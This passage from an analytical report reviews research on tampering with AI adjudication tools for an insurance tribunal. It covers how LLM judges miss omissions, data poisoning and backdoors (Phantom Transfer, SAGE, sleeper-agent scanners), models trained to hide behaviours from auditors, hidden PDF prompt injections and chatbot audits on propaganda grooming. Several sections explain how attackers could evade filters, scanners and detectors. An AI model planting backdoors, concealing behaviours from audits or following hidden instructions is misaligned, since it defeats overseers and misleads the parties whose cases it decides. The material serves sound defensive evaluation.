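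Lengthening the weaker answer changed at most 6% of the generative judges' verdicts. Better presentation had a larger effect. On another set of questions, these judges were 9 to 19 percentage points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate than when the right answer was. This gap almost disappeared for Jev and one small decision model when they had a trusted reference answer and only had to say whether each answer agreed with it. A tribunal could try the same approach for facts that it can establish independently, such as the area of the roof.

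### What a party leaves out

An insurer that files only four of its nine photographs adds nothing false to the file. Disclosure theory suggests that a tool should treat the missing photographs as grounds for suspicion, but it must first detect that they are missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges could detect errors in medical notes. The judge read the transcript of a consultation and a note summarising it. The researchers made 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and counted how often the judge scored the flawed copy lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether anything is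 missing has no text to examine.

Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. That study used different notes, so it cannot show how large the difference between doctors and models is.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. A more cautious version caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions, even though the judge had the complete transcript.

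The tribunal has no transcript of what the insurer knows. The tribunal's tool could check the survey against a list of what surveys normally contain. That would reveal a missing inspection date, but it would reveal the five missing photographs only if something in the file showed that the surveyor had taken nine.

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how missing information affects an AI judge. The total score for its judgments fell from 5.47 to 5.09 when it lost access to statutes, and to 4.95 when it lost the facts that the real court had established. The simulation also gave each side in turn a stronger case, and the effect differed between the two sides. The paper attributes this to the claimant's role, because a clearly argued claim also sets out the remedy and who is responsible. The scores do not measure how often the winner changed. None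 of these experiments gave a human judge and an AI the same one-sided file, so it is still unclear whether a tribunal's adjudicators would be harder to mislead than its AI tool.

### Poor files without deceit

A party can also damage its own case by describing it badly. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that tests of legal AI overstate how well it would serve people without lawyers, because the test questions present the relevant facts already selected and in order. That preparation is much of what a lawyer does, and real filings often lack it. In the United States, at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019, and in state courts the share is about three-quarters.

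In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, judges and clerks reported that some filings by people without lawyers were hard to read, left out important information or buried the key facts in a long story. In a controlled study, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the lay drafts lower on average, although there were exceptions on both sides. Because human judges also notice poor drafting, a fair test of an AI tool would measure whether it penalises poor drafting more than they do.

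Lou and Shin cite research showing that language models have trouble with the same faults. Models make less use of information in the middle of a long text. One study found that when a request left out a necessary fact, models assumed a value without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time.

In one experiment, researchers made 100 multiple-choice questions from law examinations harder to read by adding a typing error to every second, third or fourth word, surrounding each question with sentences about beautiful scenery, or scattering such sentences through it. Three small OpenAI models were generally less accurate on the altered questions, and their ranking changed.

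Lou and Shin acknowledge that their experiment is weak evidence about real filings. Few householders misspell every fourth word, and the models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini) are well behind current ones. The experiment tested a model answering one person's question, whereas the tribunal's tool compares two files. Lou and Shin chose scenery because it is easy to ignore, and they expect irrelevant details about the dispute itself to do more harm. A householder's account of her arguments with the roofer would be a more realistic test.

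Lou and Shin also warn that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. Training that improves reasoning helps most when the facts are complete, and they cite a finding that such training makes models 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. The gap might instead narrow if newer models cope better with disorganised text, or if householders use AI to draft their claims. Lou and Shin's experiment does not show which will happen, because it did not compare older models with newer ones or test AI-assisted drafting.

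Even a modest difference in clarity could affect who wins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a party wins only if the tool picks up three separate facts, and that it picks up each one 95% of the time in a lawyer's file and 80% of the time in a layperson's. If the misses are independent, the tool finds all three in 86% of the lawyers' files and 51% of the laypeople's. An insurer with a legal department would gain this advantage without altering, inventing or hiding anything, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong. A tool that asked the householder about a missing fact before deciding could recover some of the facts it had missed in her file.

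## Tests of tampering detection

The tribunal can look for tampering in the training data, the finished model, the documents in a case and the decision itself. Researchers have built detectors for each, and they usually test them on attacks they planted themselves, so they know which alarms are correct. A useful test measures how many tampered items the detector catches and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. It should also include attackers who know how the detector works, but few of the tests below do.

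### Why accuracy tests miss a targeted attack

Most buyers would first measure a tool's accuracy on cases with known answers, but this test can miss a targeted attack. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, after poisoning 500 of them. One of their attacks aimed to have a single chosen photograph misclassified. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, yet the classifiers scored about 94.6% on the 10,000 test photographs. One extra error in 10,000 lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

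Accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test cases don't contain the trigger. In the experiments for *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors in language models worked on more than 94% of requests that contained the trigger, while scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%. The tribunal could test its tool on all its past awards and still miss a backdoor triggered by a phrase that the insurer has not yet used.

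### Filtering the training data

The oldest filters remove outliers by measuring how far each record lies from the centre of similar records and discarding the furthest. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, adapts this to neural networks. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and saves the list of numbers that the model computes just before its answer for every example in a class. Poisoned examples with a common trigger tend to have these numbers shifted in the same direction. The defender finds the direction in which the lists vary most, scores each example by how far its list lies along that direction, and removes the highest scorers.

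Such filters estimate what is normal from data that the attacker has partly written. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang with showing that attackers can beat data filters on simple classification tasks. How well later filters work still depends heavily on the attack. Han and colleagues tested SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures, on several clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 12% and left another at 90%.

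The SAGE method starts from a few records that an expert has already checked. The CIFAR-10 test used 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known to be poisoned. A network trained on a different set of photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. SAGE compares each unchecked image with the 22 checked ones and averages the 22 labels (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), giving the closest matches the most weight. It removes the image if the average is 0.5 or more.

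Against three attacks that each aim at one photograph, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned images on average. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean, but these were about 1% or less of all the clean images. Another filter discarded about 20,000 images to find about 60 poisoned ones. SAGE did less well against backdoors, reducing their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On a larger collection with 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images.

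When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images. If a tribunal's checked sample happened to include no frost awards, SAGE might therefore remove the genuine ones. The tribunal would also need to have caught some false records already. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had subtle alterations and correct labels.

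Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about SAGE. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisoned records differ from each other, so that the known ones no longer resemble the rest, although each record might then do less damage.

### Filters that do more harm than the attack

When a tool that predicts amounts of money is attacked, a filter can make its predictions even less accurate. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that can be adjusted to trade damage for concealment. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the builder uses. They tested it on four datasets, including one of loan interest rates and one of house prices. When the attacker gave most weight to concealment, most defences left the model less accurate than it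 was with no defence.

Removing the claims furthest from the average can make the average less accurate. Suppose an archive holds 70 honest claims, spread evenly over £8,000, £9,000, £10,000, £11,000 and £12,000, and an attacker adds 30 false ones at £8,000. The average falls from £10,000 to £9,400. A defender who knows that 30 claims are false removes the 30 furthest from this average. These are the 28 honest claims for £11,000 and £12,000 and only two of the claims for £8,000. The average of the remaining claims is £8,600.

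TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed alongside their warfarin attack, works on this principle. In a small demonstration, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave it the exact number of false records, and it still began to fail when they made up about 24% of the data. The false records had by then pulled the model so far towards them that genuine records looked like the errors.

Their alternative, BayesClean, keeps records that fall within a band around the model's prediction. The band widens when the records are less consistent with each other. The defender does not have to guess how many records are false. BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data were false, and about as well at lower proportions. The attack in these comparisons targeted an undefended model, so the results don't show how well BayesClean would work against an attacker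 who had studied it.

An attacker who makes each record inconspicuous needs more of them, because each does less damage. An insurer that wrote a quarter of the archive could supply enough records, but a householder with one claim could not.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues made poisoned training data that contained almost nothing a filter could recognise. They told one language model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", and every answer in which another model detected even slight favour towards the target. The remaining answers looked short and sensible, such as an explanation of a technical term or a sentence rewritten in the passive. When they fine-tuned other models on these answers, those models still began to name the target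 as their favourite.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the exact target when asked for its favourite religion, country and so on, after the researchers applied different defences to its training data. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

| Target | Random tenth of the data deleted | Filter that knew the attack and the target | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
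| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The attack survived all 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tried, apparently including random deletion, which serves as a control. Spectral signatures had no visible effect, but with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

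The filter in the middle column was another model given a full description of the attack, including the target. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Simpler filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, so a flag rate in this range does not indicate poisoning. The filters were reasonable, since they caught every poisoned sample in an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word.

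Knowing how the data was poisoned did not help because it did not show which answers to delete. The model with the secret instruction wrote every answer, and a model without it might have written any of them. The preference seems to lie in many slight choices of wording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining to associate such choices with the target, but they have not identified which choices are responsible. Paraphrasing can preserve the association, as when "Oh, love, how dreadful" became "Oh, dear, that's awful" in one pro-British answer.

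Even a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets was right only about 30% of the time when labeling answers as clean or as poisoned for one of the four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Deleting every answer it labeled as poisoned stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

The filters had almost no chance in the main tests, because the attacker had written every answer in the dataset. If a filter removes 6% of those answers, the rest are still all poisoned. In a smaller trial, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, unlike in the 250-document experiment. Two thousand poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A version with a backdoor also survived filtering and paraphrasing when half the data were clean.

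An insurer that supplies a twentieth of the archive has far less control than this, but a contractor that uses a language model to write the tool's training examples could have that much. The researchers measured stated favourites, so it is unclear whether the same method could change a finding about a roof.

### Scanning the model for backdoors

Even if filters miss poisoned data, the tribunal can examine what the model learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for possible triggers. It then tests whether these triggers produce patterns of behaviour that distinguish backdoored models from others.

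According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most backdoors that made a model write insecure code.

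The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in text the model generates, which is less likely when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. An insurer that knew about the scanner could use a theme as the trigger, such as surveys that dwell on the age of the roof, instead of an odd reference number.

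A scanner can also inspect the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares them with the changes in clean models fine-tuned in the same way. The method flagged every backdoored model tested. At first it also flagged two of six clean models because their builder had used a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms.

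For one of the three kinds of model in that study, the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model. The tribunal would need the weights and several clean models trained in a similar way. A supplier that sells online access to its tool may provide neither.

### Auditing the model's behaviour

An audit looks for bad behaviour by questioning a model and examining how it was made. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested how well a language model could audit other models for malicious fine-tuning. The table shows the share of maliciously fine-tuned models it detected at a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless models.

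| What the auditor could do | Malicious fine-tuning detected |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Run standard benchmarks | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Use the full set of tools, including running its own code | 56.2% |

Questioning alone was close to useless, so a buyer who can do nothing else is unlikely to detect tampering. Adding more tools did not always help. With no false alarms allowed, the full set of tools detected 6.2% of malicious fine-tuning, while a smaller set detected 45.3%.

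Draganov and colleagues also audited their poisoned models. In one audit, they asked direct questions about favourites and loyalties, and another model judged the answers. The judge flagged every test of the ordinary attack, but also 30% of tests on a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing program that holds longer conversations with a model, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. In another audit, the model had to complete phrases such as "My loyalty is to". Both this audit and direct questioning did much worse when a backdoor hid the preference until the trigger appeared.

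A dishonest builder can also train a model to conceal what it has learned. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. Auditors had more success with behaviours learned from written descriptions than with those learned from demonstrations, and better training against confession made the audits harder. Passing an audit is therefore stronger evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours if its builder had no reason to prepare for the audit.

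### Hidden text in documents

Hidden instructions are easier to find than poison because a person and a model see different text in the same file. The program *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known instructions, such as a demand for a positive review. It then runs character recognition on an image of the part of the page where the passage should appear. Words that are in the file but not in the image must be hidden.

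The comparison works however the text is hidden. Murray tried white lettering, tiny type, text placed off the page and fonts that display blanks, among other methods, and the program detected the hidden text in all 26 test documents. Its false alarm rate was about 0.092%, or one document in 1,100. The recognition software could sometimes read near-white text that people cannot see, so the program blurs faint areas before running it.

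An attacker who knew the method could hide text in the same way but change its wording. By default, the program looks for ten phrases and text with a similar meaning. A sentence asking the tool to accept photographs as sufficient proof at this stage resembles none of them, so the program might never compare it with the page. The tribunal could set the program to report all hidden text, but this would produce more alarms about harmless leftover text.

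In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) trained a detector on both the structure and the text of PDFs. In a test of 2,919 files, it caught 971 of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the other 1,946, or 4%. PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier for injected commands, received only the extracted text and caught 25%. Extraction discards the position, size and colour of the words, so the tribunal should screen files before converting them to text.

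Half the clean files in this test were harmless counterparts that Thienpreecha and Subramanian had matched to the injected files. Judging by their accuracy figures, nearly all the false alarms came from that half, so the false alarm rate among ordinary filings would depend on how many of them resemble these counterparts. If one filing in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, a false alarm rate of 4% produces about 40 false alarms for every real one, while Murray's rate would produce about one.

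The detector was weaker on hiding methods that were absent from its training data. When the instruction formed an acrostic, the detector gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, slightly below chance. The files were all artificial one-page documents, and nobody tried to evade the detector. The test also shows that a benchmark can overstate a detector's ability. A simple model that used only the words in the files scored perfectly, partly by recognising markers that the researchers' software had left in them.

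### Citations

Software can look up a cited precedent to check whether it was invented, even though an invented precedent contains no hidden text. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took excerpts from American appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They also added case summaries written by language models, and many of these summaries were wrong. The checking program lists every citation, quotation and claim about a case, searches a free database of court opinions and the web, and marks each item as correct, false or unresolved.

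With GPT-5, the program found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. The program would suit a clerk who checks every flag by hand, while Claude Code would suit one with less time. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been correct, since the program also found more than ten mistakes made by the briefs' human authors.

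GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, because free copies of opinions often lack the official pagination. A party trying to mislead the tribunal would gain little from a wrong page number and more from misrepresenting the ruling in a real case that the program cannot open.

Gaps in the database also hurt honest parties. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in the free database did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A householder who relied on an obscure but genuine case could be suspected of inventing it and lack the paid subscription she would need to show it was real.

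In practice, a smaller share of the flags would probably be correct, because there would be fewer faulty citations to find. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were faulty, whereas when Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, 6.57% of its citations pointed to a case that did not exist or did not match the name.

### Forged photographs

Software may have no record to look up for a forged photograph and no second version to compare it with. Careful people can also fail at visual inspection, as the annotators who missed 86% of poisoned images did, but those alterations were designed to be too slight to see. A forger of storm damage has to change what the picture shows, so an adjudicator may do better than the annotators, or may do just as badly if the forgery is good.

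A detector's benefit can be calculated from its error rates. In the earlier example, every true claim came with a photograph, but 1% of false claims also had one by accident and about 5% had one by forgery, so a photograph had a likelihood ratio of only 17. If a detector caught 80% of the forgeries, about 1% of false claims would still have a forgery that passed, on top of the 1% with an accidental photograph. The total would be 1.99% of false claims, and the ratio would rise to 1/0.0199, or about 50. Suppose the detector also rejected one unforged photograph in ten, including the accidental ones. Then 90% of true claims and 1.89% of false ones would have a photograph that passed, and the ratio would hardly change, at 0.9/0.0189, or about 48. The tribunal would notice no loss of reliability, even though a tenth of honest householders would have lost their best evidence.

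### Checking the decision as the tool makes it

A backdoor that has escaped every earlier check still has to change the tool's output. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for this change with a technique that many systems already use to save time. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects the guesses. It normally accepts most of them, but when a trigger takes effect, the large model's output differs from the small model's guesses and the acceptance rate drops. In the main tests, this measure missed at most 0.3% of requests with a trigger.

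False alarms came mainly from short answers, in which a few rejected guesses are enough to lower the acceptance rate. The method would therefore work poorly for a tool that only writes "claim dismissed" and better for one that drafts full reasons. The check also fails if the small model has learned the same backdoor, which could easily happen if the builder fine-tuned both models on the tribunal's archive.

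Comparing the tool's reasons with the file does not require a second model. This check would have exposed every reversed decision in the hiring experiment by Roy and colleagues, but it would not expose a decision that follows correctly from a false invoice.

### Comparison with the theoretical limits

Any detector's two error rates add up to at least one minus the total variation distance between tampered and clean data, by the bound given earlier. Guessing gives a total of one.

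| Detector and test | Missed | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency filter on single answers, Phantom Transfer (United Kingdom) | 94.9% | 3.6% | 98.5% |
| Auditing agent with the full set of tools | 43.8% | 1% | 44.8% |
| Direct questioning of the model, Phantom Transfer without a backdoor | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-phrase backdoors | 12% | 0% (of 13 models) | 12% |
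| SAGE, attacks on one photograph in CIFAR-10 | 0–4% | 0.6–1% | 1–5% |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian's PDF detector | 0.2% | 4% | 4.2% |

A low total means only that the tampered and clean items in that test were very different. The next attacker's items may not be so different from clean ones, because an attacker who knows the detector has a reason to make them more alike. The high total for Phantom Transfer could mean that the filter was poor or that single answers contain almost no evidence of tampering. The second explanation is more likely, because a classifier trained on real poisoned data also did little better than chance.

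The two rows for Phantom Transfer also fit another part of the theory, which is that the more poisoned records an archive contains, the more it can differ from a clean one. Fifty thousand very slightly slanted answers can together change a model, even though nobody can pick out the slanted ones. Questioning the trained model tests their combined effect, and it worked far better than reading the answers one by one, but it still raised too many false alarms to prove that anyone had tampered with the data.

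Pichler and colleagues proved that a detector with no information about the attack must fail against some attacks, however much information it has about the clean data. SAGE avoids this limit by starting with two confirmed poisoned examples. The theorem still applies to a tribunal that has never caught an attacker, so the tribunal has to guess what kind of attack to look for.

The scanners' successes also do not contradict the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because the tests used backdoors created with poisoned training examples, not the cryptographic constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

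## Measurements of deployed systems

Researchers who plant corrupt data in a laboratory know what caused a wrong answer. Outsiders studying a deployed system can see only what attackers publish and what the system answers. They can show that someone has attempted manipulation by finding planted pages or hidden text, and they can query the system to show that its answers contain the planted claim. It is much harder to show that the attempt caused the answer, because the claim may have come from another source or the system may have repeated an assumption in the question.

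Most of these measurements concern chatbots that answer questions about the news. They are relevant to the tribunal because its tool also looks up information online, and a roofing company could publish large numbers of web pages about storm damage, as propagandists do about a war.

### The Pravda network

In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites, describes Pravda, a network of about 150 websites. Since April 2022, the network has republished material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few readers, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

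Publishing so much for so few readers makes sense if the material is meant for software. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". According to International Intrigue, Bloomberg reported on leaked documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described making 200,000 German web pages to influence AI systems. These statements are good evidence that propagandists are trying to influence AI, but not that they are succeeding, since they have budgets to justify and may exaggerate their influence.

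### Why one audit found 33.6% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. These were a neutral question about the claim, a prompt that assumed it was true, and a request for misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it added a caution. Only 56 answers (12.4%) linked to a false story on a Pravda site.

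A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to each of four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2), four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and five matched narrow claims in Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited Pravda.

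Much of the gap comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malicious ones designed to elicit falsehoods, and Alyukov and colleagues used none of that kind. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each type of prompt, but it gave the German broadcaster DW a figure of about 16% for the other two types. The wording in *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025) leaves unclear whether this is 16% of the 300 answers to those prompts or 16% of all 450 answers. In the first case, 48 of those 300 answers were false, as were 103 of the 150 answers to malicious prompts. In the second, the numbers are 72 and 79. Either way, more than half of the false answers came from the malicious prompts.

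Small changes in wording may also matter. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim, although the app was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited Pravda (appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025). But neutral questions can also lead chatbots to repeat false claims or cite Pravda. When both teams asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots said that they had, and in the second study Grok-2 cited Pravda six times out of eight.

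The two teams also counted differently, because Alyukov and colleagues recorded an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for treating flagged claims as repeated ones and for not publishing its full set of prompts. Their own sample is smaller than it looks, because all 34 citations of Pravda came from five of the 52 combinations of 13 questions and four chatbots. Copilot produced 28 of the 34. One more question that led Copilot to cite Pravda could have added eight citations and raised the rate noticeably.

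Citing Pravda and repeating a false claim were largely separate failures. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda, and only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. A monitor that tracked only links to Pravda would have missed most of the false answers.

### Grooming and gaps in the information

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds few reliable sources to cite. They point out that none of the 96 answers to broad questions cited Pravda, compared with 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 answers to the narrow ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question.

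That last step is doubtful. Planted text should have the most effect where little honest text competes with it, for the same reason that ten false awards about frost matter more than ten about ordinary gales. Successful grooming would therefore produce the same pattern as a data void, so these results cannot be used to distinguish the two. Both explanations can also be true, since grooming concerns why the pages exist and data voids concern where they have an effect. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure to false stories and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming as the targeting of data voids.

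Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. This is a fair point about the network's method, but bulk publishing will still fill many voids that nobody chose to target.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested models that search the web on 56 data voids, using pages the researchers controlled. The models cited or used the planted content in 149 answers and gave no warning about it in 73.2% of those. Such a test can establish cause because the researchers know where the claim came from, but it can't show how often people ask questions that lead to data voids.

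In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation online, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a list of 191 suspect sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites had appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers, but in only one once the list was applied. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the claims could easily have come from other sources. Pravda only republishes material from elsewhere, and *“Pravda” Network*, an investigation by the Finnish company CheckFirst, found more than 1,900 links to it in 44 language editions of Wikipedia.

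### Measurements from 2026

In July 2026 NewsGuard repeated the exercise with the US broadcaster NPR, asking six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 newer claims spread by Russia, China or Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the answers debunked the claim. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot answer as a failure if it did not challenge the false claim. Chatbots failed less often than searches. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time.

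Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on 50 lurid claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions on the source, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model through the developer interface, not the public ChatGPT.

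GDI got the highest rate by asking only about topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Test | Questions | Answers | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, a third of prompts malicious | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33.6% | Repeated the claim, even with a caution |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, broad and narrow | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% | Confirmed the claim |
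| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent claims, neutral and leading | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 25% | Anything short of a full debunking |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned source | 3,000 from 5 models | 16.6% | Endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 256 from 2 models | About 70% | Repeated the claim, even if rebutted |

GDI's 70% counts every answer that repeated a claim, and would be lower if it counted only answers that presented the claim as true. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated a claim and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. A single run can also be misleading. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a particular village, the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as a fact.

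Because of these differences, the table does not reliably show a trend. Even NewsGuard's own figures are not all directly comparable. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed on Pravda's claims 24% of the time, counting answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim as failures. The equivalent figure for March is 51.8%, rather than the 33.6% that excludes such answers. The failure rate therefore more than halved in two months, either because the chatbots improved or because the questions were easier.

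Results depend as much on the definition of a bad source as on the choice of questions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a US think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers, but the top sources it listed included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda. When journalists at the German broadcaster NDR looked for Pravda alone, chatbots named it as a source for two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

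Researchers chose the questions in all these tests, so none can show how often ordinary users receive planted claims. Web traffic reflects real use more closely. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports an analysis that found at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites in the last three months of 2025. These visits show that people followed the links, but not whether the chatbot had endorsed the content or warned against it.

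### Live search and training

A false claim can reach a chatbot through a live search or through its training data, and dates can sometimes show which. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February. No developer trains and releases a model in two weeks, so the chatbot must have found the article through a search. Most of the claims in NPR's test were probably also too recent to be in the models' training data. The audits are therefore mainly evidence about search, where a developer can block a site immediately.

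To measure attacks on training data, researchers have to look at the data itself. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by roughly 2 billion items a month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. If all 40,000 were in one monthly crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it.

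DFRLab concludes that this will "almost certainly" skew future models, citing the 250-document experiment. But the trigger in that experiment had no honest text to compete with, whereas Pravda's articles compete with other websites' coverage of Ukraine. The test of brand preferences by Graf and colleagues is a closer match, since it used no trigger and a similar share of poison. The effect occurred whether or not the poison was written as a chat between a user and an assistant. But it faded with clean fine-tuning, and the share was measured in the text that the models actually trained on, whereas Pravda's pages first have to pass the developer's filters. Some developers remove these pages deliberately, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for a European language model.

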